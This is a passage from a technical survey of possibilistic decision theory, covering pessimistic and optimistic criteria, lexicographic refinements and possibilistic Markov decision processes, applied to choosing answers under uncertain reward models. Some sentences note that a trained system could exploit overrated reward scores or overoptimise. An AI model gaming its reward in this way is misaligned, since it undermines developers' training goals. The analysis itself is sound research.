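*Weakening Commensurability Hypothesis in Possibilistic Qualitative Decision Theory* (Zapico, 2001) relaxes the requirements on h. The usual theory needs a degree of possibility for every satisfaction level, so nine levels would need nine degrees, and a developer may be able to distinguish only four or five. Zapico shows which preferences result without this condition. They may violate the continuity axiom, but they satisfy a weaker version of it. This makes the theory usable with a coarse scale of possibility, but it doesn't prevent the reversal, because the developer must still decide how the two scales correspond.

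Fargier and Perny do without the common scale. They study the lifting rule, which prefers one action to another if the event "the first is at least as good" is more likely than the event "the second is at least as good". The rule uses only the ranking of the outcomes and the likelihood of events, so squaring the rewards cannot affect it. It also compares actions under each reward function separately. It therefore prefers action a to action b in the first example, where a was better under all three candidate functions even though the two actions' fuzzy ranges overlapped.

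Fargier and Perny prove that the rule is severely limited. With ordinary probabilities, it can produce cycles. If three reward functions are equally probable, f can beat g under two of them, g can beat h under two, and h can beat f under two. When there are at least three distinct levels of outcome, strict preferences are transitive only if one group of states outweighs all the others. One act then beats another if it is better in every state of that group, and if those states conflict, there is no strict preference. Under total ignorance the group contains every state, so one answer can beat another only if it is at least as good under every reward function.

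If the developer also wants a complete and transitive ranking, with indifference transitive too, the group shrinks to a single state. The ranking then follows the most plausible reward function whenever that function scores two answers differently. Suppose that function has possibility 1 and scores two answers at 0.81 and 0.80, while another with possibility 0.9 scores them at 0 and 0.80. The ranking must put the first answer ahead because of a 0.01 difference, even though it is highly plausible that this answer is disastrous. The pessimistic criterion, which relies on a questionable common scale, gives the answers values of 0.1 and 0.8 and so favours the second.

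## Why the criteria leave dominated actions tied, and how lexicographic rules break the ties

Even with a common scale, the pessimistic criterion can give a better answer the same value as a worse one, as it did in the sure-thing example. Suppose reward functions R₁ and R₂ are both fully possible. Answer F scores 0.2 under R₁ and 0.8 under R₂, while answer G scores 0.2 and 0.4. F equals G under R₁ and is better under R₂, yet both have a pessimistic value of 0.2.

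One action strictly Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in every state that isn't excluded and better in at least one of them. A criterion is efficient if it always ranks the dominating action higher. Expected utility is efficient as long as every state that isn't excluded has a probability above 0. Fargier and Sabbadin (2003) point out in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* that qualitative decision models generally aren't efficient, and name the possibilistic criteria among the most prominent examples.

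The drowning effect causes these ties: one plausible extreme outcome determines an action's value, and differences in the other outcomes have no effect. Here the score of 0.2 under R₁ determines the value, whatever the score under R₂. Under the optimistic criterion the extreme outcome is a good one, so an answer with rewards 1 and 0.8 and an answer with rewards 1 and 0.4 both have a value of 1.

Low possibility can hide a difference too. Action a, from the first example with three candidate reward functions, had a higher reward than action b under all of them. With the rewards divided by 10, the pessimistic calculation is:

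| Reward function | Floor (1 − possibility) | Reward of a | Reward of b | a counts as | b counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| R₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R₃ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both actions have a pessimistic value of 0.3. The floor under R₂ raises b's reward from 0.2 to 0.3, which equals a's reward before the floor is applied. So the criterion can rank two actions equally even when one is better under every candidate function.

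The criterion can't rank the dominated action strictly higher, because raising a reward never lowers a minimum or a maximum. The harm therefore depends on how common ties are and how they affect training.

### Six values for 31,031 distributions

On a finite scale, an action's value must be one of the levels. Take the scale from the example of answers A, B and C, with six possible rewards and six degrees of possibility. At least one reward must have degree 1, so there are 6⁶ − 5⁶ = 31,031 different possibility distributions over the rewards. The pessimistic criterion sorts them into six classes:

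| Pessimistic value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distributions | 7,776 | 12,519 | 8,279 | 2,281 | 175 | 1 |

Two distributions drawn at random would tie about 30% of the time. *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* similarly counts 2n − 1 possible values for Giang and Shenoy's pairs on a scale of n levels, or 11 here. Using the optimistic criterion to break ties under the pessimistic criterion allows at most n² values, or 36. Both numbers are still far smaller than 31,031.

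More levels would mean fewer ties, but the developer has to be able to tell the levels apart. *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations*, the abstract of a talk on the Sugeno integral, states that an absolute qualitative scale must have few levels for people to make sense of it.

If a developer used the pessimistic value as the effective reward, tied answers would receive the same reward. By the closed form of the KL-regularised policy, two such answers keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives G three times as often as F, so does the trained policy, for any β.

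A continuous scale makes exact ties rarer, but the criterion still has flat regions. If an answer scored 0.2 under both functions, raising only one score would leave the criterion's value unchanged. An optimiser that makes one small change at a time might never find the pair of changes that raises it.

Overoptimisation comes from optimising for differences in score that don't reflect quality, and on a plateau there are no differences to optimise for. That might be a reason to leave some ties unbroken, but it is a poor reason to leave F and G tied, because no plausible reward function favours G.

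### Comparing sorted lists

Leximin is the usual way to break ties left by a minimum. It sorts each action's rewards from worst to best and ranks the actions by the first position where their lists differ, with the higher reward ranked first. F's list is 0.2, 0.8 and G's is 0.2, 0.4, so F ranks higher because of the second position. Leximax sorts from best to worst instead, and would rank rewards of 1 and 0.8 above rewards of 1 and 0.4.

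Leximin is still very cautious. With three reward functions, it ranks rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 above rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 1. No gain at a later position, however large, can make up for a loss at an earlier one.

These rules treat all states as equally plausible. Leximin could take possibility into account if it were applied to the adjusted figures, which are the higher of each state's satisfaction and floor. This separates a from b, but it can fail when a state's floor is higher than both answers' rewards. Suppose one answer has reward 0.5 under a fully possible function and 0.5 under another function with possibility 0.2, while a second answer has 0.5 and 0.3. The unlikely function has a floor of 0.8, so both answers have the adjusted figures 0.5 and 0.8, and leximin ties them despite the difference between 0.5 and 0.3.

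The full refinement therefore keeps both numbers for every state. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, set it out for single decisions before extending it to sequences of them. The pessimistic version works as follows:

1. For each state that isn't excluded, write down 1 − possibility and satisfaction as a pair, with the larger number first.
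2. Sort the action's pairs from worst to best. A pair is worse if its first number is lower, or if the first numbers are equal and its second is lower.
3. Compare the two actions' worst pairs, then their second-worst pairs, and so on until two pairs differ. The action with the better pair wins.

F has the pairs (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0), and G has (0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0). Their worst pairs match, and F wins on the next pair. Action a beats b on the worst pair, which is (0.3, 0.3) for a and (0.3, 0.2) for b. In the example with the high floor, the pair (0.8, 0.5) beats (0.8, 0.3).

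The optimistic version pairs possibility with satisfaction, writes the smaller number first in each pair, and compares the actions' pairs from best to worst. Under two fully possible reward functions, an action with rewards of 1 and 0.8 has the pairs (1, 1) and (0.8, 1), while an action with rewards of 1 and 0.4 has (1, 1) and (0.4, 1). Their best pairs are equal, so the first action ranks higher because its second pair is better.

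In the pessimistic version, the first number of an action's worst pair is its pessimistic value. When two actions have different pessimistic values, the new rule therefore ranks them as the old one does. It only breaks the old rule's ties, which is why Ben Amor and colleagues call it a refinement. The rule is also efficient, because improving an action's reward in one state improves one pair and leaves the others unchanged.

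The rule also breaks other ties, and not always in favour of the more cautious answer. Answers B and C both had a pessimistic value of 0.4. B's worst pair is (0.4, 0.2), from a reward of 0.2 with possibility 0.6, and C's is (0.4, 0), from its certain reward of 0.4. B therefore ranks higher, although C is the safe default. The rule breaks too many ties for a developer who wants only dominance to break them.

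### Expected utility with extreme numbers

Both refined rules are forms of expected utility. Fargier and Sabbadin proved this in work published in 2003 and extended in a 2005 journal article. The probabilities and utilities in their theorem are "big-stepped", meaning that each level outweighs all lower levels combined.

*A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations* (Dubois and Fargier, 2012) defines a probability distribution as big-stepped if the probability of each state exceeds the total probability of all less probable states. States may share the same probability. For example, if four reward functions have possibilities 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05 qualify, because 0.4 > 0.15 + 0.05 and 0.15 > 0.05.

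Drowning can also leave events tied, and these probabilities break the ties. The events "the first or the third function is correct" and "the first or the fourth function is correct" both have possibility 1 and necessity 0, so possibility theory can't separate them, even though the third function is more plausible than the fourth. The first event has probability 0.55 and the second has 0.45. Dubois and Fargier state that every possibility distribution on a finite set has a matching big-stepped probability, which ranks events exactly as leximax does.

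For decisions, the rewards also need numbers separated by big steps. The smallest useful example has three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) and two reward functions, R₁ with possibility 1 and R₂ with possibility 0.5. The top level is assigned the number 1, the middle 0.1 and the bottom 0.001. Each reward function's weight is the number assigned to its possibility, so R₁ has weight 1 and R₂ has weight 0.1. The pessimistic criterion is concerned with losses, so each reward r gets a loss equal to the number assigned to 1 − r. A reward of 1 has a loss of 0.001, a reward of 0.5 has a loss of 0.1, and a reward of 0 has a loss of 1.

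There are nine possible answers. This table ranks them from best to worst by the refined pessimistic rule:

| Rewards under R₁ and R₂ | U_pes | Pairs, worst first | Total weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | (1, 0), (1, 0.5) | 0.0011 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) | 0.0110 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0), (1, 0.5) | 0.1001 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0), (1, 0) | 0.1010 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1100 |
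| 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) | 0.2000 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0.5) | 1.0001 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0100 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | (0, 0), (0.5, 0) | 1.1000 |

The losses rise from the top row to the bottom, so ranking by smallest loss gives the same order as comparing pairs. Dividing the weights by their sum, 1.1, gives probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.09 and makes the totals expected losses. The pessimistic criterion sorts the nine answers into only three groups, while the refined rule separates all nine.

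The numbers work because the square of each one is greater than the next one down multiplied by the number of states: 1² > 2 × 0.1 and 0.1² > 2 × 0.001. Each state contributes its weight times its loss. If both factors are at some level or above, their product is at least the square of that level's number. This exceeds the combined contributions of any two states that each have a factor at a lower level, so smaller failings cannot add up to outweigh a larger one. Ben Amor and colleagues give a condition for decision trees that reduces to this one for a single decision, apart from the adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

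### What the probabilities mean

The theorem shows that the refined ranking, unlike the original criteria, is efficient and obeys the sure-thing principle, so the score that F and G share under R₁ no longer affects the comparison between them. It also shows that ordinal rules need not be irrational by the standards of expected utility, since a chooser who follows the refined rules behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser.

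But the numbers aren't estimates of anything. Replacing 1, 0.1 and 0.001 with 1, 0.01 and 0.00001 lowers the probability of R₂ from 9% to 1% but leaves all nine answers in the same order. Dubois and Fargier call the numerical values immaterial, because only the order of the states matters. A developer who found the 9% in a system's settings would be wrong to read it as the chance that R₂ is correct, and data on how often R₂ is correct could not improve the figure.

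The numbers also quickly become extreme. With ten reward functions and six levels, the condition on squares forces the lowest number below 10⁻³¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding such a number to a much larger one has no effect, and the ties return. Ben Amor and colleagues found such rounding errors in tests on multi-step decisions.

In a single decision, a developer can avoid the numbers by sorting the pairs and comparing them, which takes little computation. This yields a winner but no usable effective reward. That may be enough for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which learn from comparisons, although no study seems to have tried it. The comparison could also allow a new kind of exploitation, because once several answers tie under R₁, the system would favour whichever scores highest under R₂, even if R₂ overrates it.

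A refinement keeps every strict preference of the original criterion, so it also keeps the problems that come with those preferences. Squaring the rewards of answers A and B reversed the pessimist's choice, and it reverses the refined choice too. The refined rule depends on the common scale as much as the original does.

It also has a weakness that the original criterion doesn't share. It counts states, so duplicating a reward function can change which answer wins. Suppose answer H scores 0.4 under R₁ and 0.2 under R₂, with both functions fully possible. F's sorted list is 0.2, 0.8 and H's is 0.2, 0.4, so F wins. If the developer then adds an exact copy of R₁, F's list becomes 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and H's becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, so H wins. The pessimistic value of both answers is 0.2 before and after the copy is added.

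The expected-utility version shows why this happens. Equally possible states get equal probabilities, so under total ignorance the big-stepped distribution is uniform, and adding a copy of a reward function doubles that function's weight. Possibility theory was supposed to avoid turning ignorance into definite odds. This matters in practice for reward optimisation because reward models trained on the same data may be near-copies of one another. The number of near-copies would then depend on how many models the developer chose to train, which has nothing to do with how plausible they are.

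### Merging copies and discarding shared scores

The refined binary utility in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* extends Giang and Shenoy's pairs by keeping two ranked lists, one of the different ways the best prize could come about and one of the ways the worst prize could. It deletes duplicates from each list, so copies do not affect it.

One of the paper's examples compares two options. The first is a middling prize worth exactly as much as an even gamble between the best and worst prizes. The second is a gamble between a good prize and a poor one, both fully possible. The original pairs give both options the value ⟨1, 1⟩, but in the longer lists, the second option has an additional, less plausible way to reach each of the best and worst prizes. A pessimistic version of the rule therefore ranks the first option higher, an optimistic version ranks the second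 higher, and a neutral version leaves them incomparable.

Another example in the paper compares a sure second-best prize with a gamble between the best and second-best prizes. The paper ranks the gamble higher because it offers two fully possible ways to reach the best outcome. By the paper's own definition, however, the rule should delete the repeated entry, which would leave the options tied. Ben Amor and colleagues argue more generally that a criterion that merges duplicates still suffers from drowning.

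If plain leximin merges equal rewards, it can leave a dominated answer tied with a better one. Suppose three reward functions are all fully possible, and one answer has rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 while another has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The first answer dominates the second, but removing repeats reduces both lists to 0.2 and 0.8, so the answers tie. Counting repeats breaks the tie, but the developer must then make sure that no function appears more than once in the list of candidates.

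Another approach ignores the states in which two actions have the same outcome. Grabisch (2006), in *Some lexicographic approaches to the Sugeno integral*, surveys rules of this type alongside the lexicographic ones. For F and G, the developer would discard R₁ and compare 0.8 with 0.4 under R₂. This is easy to explain, but the resulting ties aren't transitive. F and H differ under both functions and have the same minimum, so they tie. H and G tie for the same reason, yet F beats G. No assignment of a single number to each answer can reproduce that pattern, so the rule can't supply an effective reward. Dubois and Fargier describe the same difficulty when two events are compared only on the states they don't share.

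### Refining the Sugeno integral

The pessimistic and optimistic criteria are both Sugeno integrals, and the same methods apply to all Sugeno integrals. *Making discrete Sugeno integrals more discriminant* studies versions of leximin and leximax for this family. *Lexicographic Refinements of Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois and Fargier, 2007) instead maps the levels of the common scale to real numbers, which changes the Sugeno integral into a Choquet integral, a kind of average for non-additive weights. The Choquet integral starts from the action's lowest reward and adds each further increase in reward, multiplied by the capacity of the set of states where the reward is at least that high.

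Changing the integral still leaves F and G tied. When both reward functions are fully possible, the necessity of R₂ alone is 0, so F's value is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, the same as G's. The capacity must be refined as well, and the talk on qualitative and quantitative scales reports that a belief function or its counterpart, a plausibility function, can always refine it. A belief function spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of states, then gives each event the total weight of the sets inside it.

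Suppose R₁ and R₂ each get weight 0.1 and the set containing both gets 0.8. F's value is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, and G's is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. With two reward functions, the value is 90% of the worst reward plus 10% of the best. On the six-level scale, this rule never overturns a strict preference of the pessimistic criterion, because the best reward can add at most 0.1 and neighbouring levels are 0.2 apart. A finer scale would need a smaller weight on the best reward.

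These values are moderate enough to serve as an effective reward, and training on them would tend to favour F. However, the calculation treats the distance from 0.2 to 0.8 as three times the distance from 0.2 to 0.4, while a ranking of the rewards gives only their order.

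## Decisions in sequence: possibilistic Markov decision processes

The rules so far apply to a single decision. An AI agent takes many actions in a row, and each one affects the situations it will face next. Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The standard version uses transition probabilities and adds up the rewards. *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making* (Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang, 1998) extended Dubois and Prade's two criteria to sequences of decisions by replacing the probabilities and sums with ordinal counterparts.

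### The model and a small example

A possibilistic Markov decision process has four parts:

- a finite set of states;
- a set of actions for each state;
- a degree π(s′ | s, a), which measures how possible it is that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- a satisfaction degree μ(s) for each state, on the same scale as possibility.

A policy assigns an action to every state, and a trajectory τ is a sequence of states that the policy could produce. The possibility of a trajectory, π(τ), is the lowest possibility among its transitions. Its utility, μ(τ), is the lowest satisfaction among its states. The two criteria then have the same form as before, with trajectories in place of outcomes:

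U_pes = min over τ of max(μ(τ), 1 − π(τ)),

U_opt = max over τ of min(μ(τ), π(τ)).

Ben Amor and colleagues illustrate the model with a start-up owner who is rich but unknown and can either save money or advertise. Satisfaction is 0.5 for being rich and unknown, 0.7 for rich and famous, and 0.3 for poor and unknown. If the owner saves, the most plausible outcome is no change, but poverty has possibility 0.2. Advertising is certain to make the owner famous. In the other two states the owner can only save. A poor owner stays poor, while a famous owner is equally likely, in the possibilistic sense, to stay famous or become unknown again.

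Over two steps, the two policies have these trajectories:

| Policy | Trajectory | Possibility | Utility | Counts for U_pes as | Counts for U_opt as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | unknown, poor, poor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Save | unknown, unknown, poor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Save | unknown, unknown, unknown | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advertise | unknown, famous, famous | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
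| Advertise | unknown, famous, unknown | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both policies have value 0.5 under both criteria, although only saving risks poverty. This is the drowning effect again. The starting state's satisfaction of 0.5 caps the utility of every trajectory, which hides the benefit of fame. The low possibility of poverty hides the harm from saving.

### Planning backwards without a discount factor

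The number of trajectories grows very quickly with the number of steps, so a planner works backwards from the final states instead of listing them all. The value of a final state is its satisfaction. For earlier states,

U_pes(s) = min(μ(s), max over a of min over s′ of max(U_pes(s′), 1 − π(s′ | s, a))),

U_opt(s) = min(μ(s), max over a of max over s′ of min(U_opt(s′), π(s′ | s, a))).

These are the possibilistic counterparts of the Bellman equations for expected rewards. The pessimist plans as though an opponent picked the next state from those that are plausible enough. The optimist plans as though it could pick the next state itself, an assumption Sabbadin and colleagues consider unreasonable in practice. They proved that working backwards gives an optimal policy under either criterion. Because the pessimistic value is a minimum, it cannot rise as the planner examines more next states,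 so the planner can abandon an action as soon as this value drops below that of the best action found so far.

When a task has no fixed end, summed rewards can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each later reward. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its original weight. The possibilistic version converges without one, for three reasons:

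1. The updates use only maximum, minimum and order reversal, so the values never leave the finite scale.
2. If the planner starts with U(s) = μ(s), the first update can only lower a value, because μ(s) caps the result. Lower inputs never produce higher outputs, so every later update can only lower the values too.
3. With n states and m levels, there can be at most n(m − 1) reductions. For 25 states and five levels, this is 100.

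Because there is no discounting, a bad state a thousand steps away affects the planner's recommendation as much as the same state one step away, provided that it is equally possible.

Sabbadin (1999) studies a variant in which only the system's final state matters. The values then rise instead of falling, and the convergence argument needs a "stay" action that keeps the system in its current state, so that extra time can never reduce what the system can achieve.

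Correct values do not guarantee a correct policy. Drougard, Farges and colleagues (2013), in *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs*, give an example in which an agent in a worthless state can stay there or move to an ideal one. Once the values have converged, the worthless state has value 1, because the agent can always move later. Staying now therefore also has value 1, and a planner that accepts any action with the highest value might stay forever. A discount factor would break the tie by reducing the value of moving later. Drougard and colleagues instead record a new action only when it strictly raises a state's value, which only moving does, in the first round. They proved that their algorithm finds an optimal policy under the optimistic criterion, but left the pessimistic case open.

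### When one poor step should decide

Taking the minimum along a trajectory is very different from adding up rewards. Here are two trajectories of four steps each:

| Satisfaction at each step | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The minimum favours the uniformly mediocre trajectory, because one poor step determines the other trajectory's value. This ranking is right for tasks that require an agent to stay above a floor. By the threshold reading, a policy's pessimistic value is at least λ exactly when every trajectory with possibility above 1 − λ stays in states with satisfaction of at least λ. If an agent manages a company's servers, such a guarantee is more useful than a high total, because a thousand quick repairs would not make up for one deleted customer database.

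The minimum is wrong for tasks in which progress accumulates. An agent that makes one clumsy edit and then fixes fifty bugs would get the same value as an agent that makes the edit and stops. In *Structured Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams*, Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2014) faced this problem in a standard test where a rover earns points for collecting good rock samples. Their model could not add the points, so they included a counter of checked rocks in the state. A developer can track other totals the same way, but each counter multiplies the number of states.

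Taking the minimum also means that after one poor step, nothing the agent does can raise the value of the whole trajectory, so an optimal policy may behave badly from then on. Working backwards avoids this, because the planner chooses the best action in each state regardless of what happened before. Sabbadin notes that every policy found this way is still optimal from any later stage onwards.

The model does not add up repeated risks, even with backward planning. If an accident has a probability of 1% at each of 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one accident is 63%. If the accident instead has a possibility of 0.01 at each step, its possibility over all 100 steps is still 0.01. In the start-up example, poverty has possibility 0.2 whether the owner saves once or a hundred times.

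This is consistent if the degrees are only ordinal. But if each degree is meant as an upper bound on a probability, the bound fails over a long task, because small risks at each step can together make an accident likely. This is a serious weakness for agents that take thousands of actions. A developer who took the degrees from confidence intervals would have to raise them before applying the trajectory formula.

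### Uncertain rewards along a trajectory

The published model treats satisfaction as known and transitions as uncertain. When a language model writes a single answer, roughly the reverse is true, because adding a word to the text has a known effect but the reward is uncertain. The two formulas still give a useful result when the planner considers several candidate reward functions. The following derivation applies possibility theory and is not a finding from the literature on reward models.

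Suppose that reward function R has possibility π(R) and gives each state s a satisfaction R(s). The same function applies throughout the task, and the agent learns nothing about it along the way. For a fixed sequence of states s₁, s₂ and so on, the utility under R is the minimum of R(s_t) over all steps t. The pessimistic value is therefore

min over R of max(min over t of R(s_t), 1 − π(R))

= min over t of [min over R of max(R(s_t), 1 − π(R))].

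The two lines are equal because the maximum distributes over the minimum. The expression in square brackets is the pessimistic value of a single state. A developer could therefore replace each state's uncertain reward with its pessimistic value and plan as though the rewards were known, without loss, even if the errors at different steps were closely related. The result also holds for uncertain transitions if the planner combines their possibilities with those of the reward functions by taking the minimum.

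The shortcut does not work for the optimistic criterion or for averaged rewards. Suppose two reward functions are fully possible, one giving rewards of 1 and 0 to two successive steps and the other giving 0 and 1. The optimistic value of the whole sequence is 0, because each function gives one of the steps a reward of 0, yet each step on its own has an optimistic value of 1. If the rewards are averaged over the steps instead, the sequence is worth 0.5 under both functions. Each step on its own still has a pessimistic value of 0, so applying the pessimistic criterion step by step would be far too cautious.

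### Separating saving from advertising

To break the tie between saving and advertising, Ben Amor and colleagues extend the leximin and leximax comparisons to policies. They describe each trajectory by a list of all its satisfaction degrees and transition possibilities, instead of only the lowest of each. The optimistic version has three steps:

1. Sort each trajectory's list from its lowest number to its highest.
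2. Rank each policy's trajectories from best to worst by comparing their lists from the lowest number up.
3. Compare the two policies' best trajectories, then their second-best, and so on until two lists differ.

| Rank | Save | Advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1 |
| Third | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 1 | none |

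The first number in each top row is the ordinary optimistic value, 0.5. The second number is higher for advertising, so advertising wins. The comparison ends before it reaches the trajectories that lead to poverty, so advertising would win even if saving were perfectly safe.

The pessimistic version replaces each possibility with 1 minus that possibility, sorts each list from the highest number down, and compares the worst trajectories first. Ben Amor and colleagues state that it preserves every strict preference of U_pes, but an example contradicts this. Suppose two trajectories start in the same ideal state, with no uncertainty. The first continues through states with satisfaction 0.6 and 0.6, the second through 0.5 and 0.9. U_pes ranks the first higher, at 0.6 against 0.5. The sorted lists are 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 and 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0, so the lexicographic rule ranks the second higher. The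 rule compares the highest satisfaction along a trajectory before the lowest, while U_pes depends on the lowest.

A companion paper on finite horizons by Ben Amor and colleagues avoids this problem because it gives satisfaction degrees only to final states. If the start-up owner cares only about the final state, both policies again have a pessimistic value of 0.5. Their worst trajectories both have the list (0.5, 0, 0). The next-worst lists are (0.8, 0.3, 0) for saving and (0.7, 0, 0) for advertising, so the pessimistic rule, although meant to be cautious, chooses saving, the policy with the worse possible outcome. That outcome, poverty, is implausible enough to count as 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 for ending up famous.

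Comparing complete lists also takes a lot of computation. If every action has two possible next states, a policy can have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, trajectories over 25 steps. Ben Amor and colleagues therefore keep only the first few rows and columns of the sorted table. Keeping one row and one column gives the ordinary optimistic criterion, and keeping more gives a finer comparison. They proved that trimming the table after every step produces the same result as trimming it once at the end.

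They tested the optimistic version on random problems of 5 to 25 steps, with 25 states, four actions per state and two possible next states per action. Each setting had 100 problems. With a limit of 200 rows and 200 columns, the trimmed method agreed with the exact solution in about 90% of cases. Agreement fell as the number of steps grew, but not below 70%. The column limit had no effect in these tests, since even a 25-step trajectory has only 51 numbers. The row limit could matter only from eight steps onwards, because seven steps give at most 128 trajectories.

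The calculation took less than a second for 25 steps with 40 rows and 40 columns. A second test compared value iteration, which repeats the backward updates until nothing changes, with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

| Rows and columns kept | Policy iteration: seconds | Policy iteration: rounds | Value iteration: seconds | Value iteration: rounds |
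|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.029 | 3.2 | 0.030 | 6.75 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.042 | 4.33 | 0.052 | 9.25 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.064 | 5.6 | 0.082 | 16.11 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.091 | 9.7 | 0.100 | 20.2 |

Policy iteration was slightly faster throughout. The problems were tiny compared with those a language model faces. Agreement with the exact lexicographic solution also does not show that the chosen actions led to good outcomes.

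### Hidden states and asking questions

An agent often cannot observe the whole state, so it has to maintain a belief, a distribution over the possible states, and revise it after each observation. There are infinitely many probability distributions over even two states, but a finite scale allows only finitely many possibility distributions. With n states and m levels, there are mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ. Sabbadin used this fact to turn a partially observable problem into an ordinary possibilistic one, in which each belief is a state.

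In one of his examples, a robot must reach a corner of a three-by-three room but can sense only the walls next to it. If it starts in complete ignorance, only eight beliefs can arise, and the values stop changing after four rounds. The resulting policy has a pessimistic value of at least 0.8 from any starting belief.

The number of beliefs is usually much larger, about 3.7 trillion for 18 states and five levels. Drougard and colleagues reduce it by separating the part of the state that the agent can see from the part that it cannot. If the 18 states combine nine visible positions with two hidden possibilities, there are only 81 combinations of position and belief.

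Reward uncertainty fits this structure well because the agent can see the state of its task, while the correct reward function is hidden and does not change. Three candidate functions and five possibility levels would give only 61 beliefs for each visible state. No study seems to have used the model in this way, but a small example shows how it would work.

In an earlier example, answer g was ideal under R₁ and worthless under R₂, answer h was the reverse, and answer f had a reward of 0.3 under both. The pessimist chose f. Suppose the agent can first ask the user which function is correct. The user's satisfaction with having to answer a question is 0.8, and the reply is misleading with possibility 0.4. If the user indicates R₁, that function keeps possibility 1 and R₂ falls to 0.4, so g has a pessimistic value of 0.6. Asking is therefore worth min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, twice the value of choosing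 f immediately. Asking would lose its advantage only if the possibility of a misleading reply rose to 0.7.

Asking the same question again would not help. A possibilistic update gives each hypothesis the lower of its previous degree and the degree to which it allows the new observation, then raises the highest degree to 1 if necessary. Further replies in favour of R₁ would therefore leave R₂ at 0.4. By contrast, if independent replies were each correct with probability 80%, one reply would reduce the probability of R₂ from 50% to 20%, and a second to about 6%.

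### When possibilistic planners did better

Not accumulating weak evidence helped in an experiment by Drougard and colleagues. A simulated robot on a ten-by-ten grid had to identify the correct one of two targets and reach it. The robot knew its position and took a picture of both targets at every step. It earned 100 points for reaching the correct target and lost one for each step.

Both planners assumed that distant pictures were less reliable, but the probabilistic one also assumed that they were right more often than not. In the simulations, pictures taken from more than four squares away were wrong more than half the time. Over 10,000 runs for each comparison, these wrong pictures reduced the probabilistic planner's score more than the possibilistic planner's. The possibilistic planner also did better when both started with a strong belief in the wrong target and distant pictures were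 wrong 80% of the time.

The difference came from how the planners updated their beliefs. The probabilistic robot added up many misleading pictures and moved towards the wrong target. Close to that target, it took good pictures and turned around, but it then had to cross the area where pictures were unreliable, and they misled it again. The possibilistic robot ignored any picture less reliable than the one behind its current belief, and changed that belief as soon as a more reliable picture contradicted it.

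The test favoured the possibilistic planner because the probabilistic planner was given a wrong model. With correct probabilities, a probabilistic planner could have treated a distant picture as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Drougard and colleagues accept that qualitative models may be inappropriate when some probabilistic information is available. Their planner also used the optimistic criterion to choose its route. They considered this choice safe because the robot could not get stuck in a bad state. The experiment is therefore not evidence that the pessimistic criterion works well in dangerous tasks.

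A similar problem could arise when several reward models share a mistake because they were trained on the same data. A probabilistic method that treated the models as independent would become more confident with each additional one. A possibilistic update would avoid this, but it would also ignore additional models whose errors really were independent.

The 2014 experiments tested whether possibilistic planning could save time. The new planner, PPUDD, stores values in decision diagrams, which merge groups of states that have the same value. Adding and multiplying probabilities creates many different values, so few states merge. Possibilistic planning instead takes minimums and maximums, which never create new values, so the diagrams stay small.

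On a set of navigation problems, the probabilistic planner SPUDD ran out of memory from the sixth problem onwards, while PPUDD was faster by several orders of magnitude. The robot could disappear during a move, and PPUDD's results depended on how the researchers converted this risk into a possibility. When they gave disappearance possibility 1, PPUDD reached the goal about as often as SPUDD on the problems SPUDD could solve. When they instead gave possibility 1 to the more probable outcome and kept the original probability for the other, PPUDD found shorter routes but reached the goal less often.

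On the rock-sampling test, PPUDD earned a higher expected reward than APPL, an approximate probabilistic planner, with the same computing time. Drougard and colleagues attribute this to PPUDD solving a simplified model exactly, while APPL only approximated a solution to the exact model. The rival planners date from 1999 to 2010, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about current software. They still show that an ordinal model can be a useful approximation even when the true probabilities are known, at least when computing time or memory is scarce.

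### Learning the degrees

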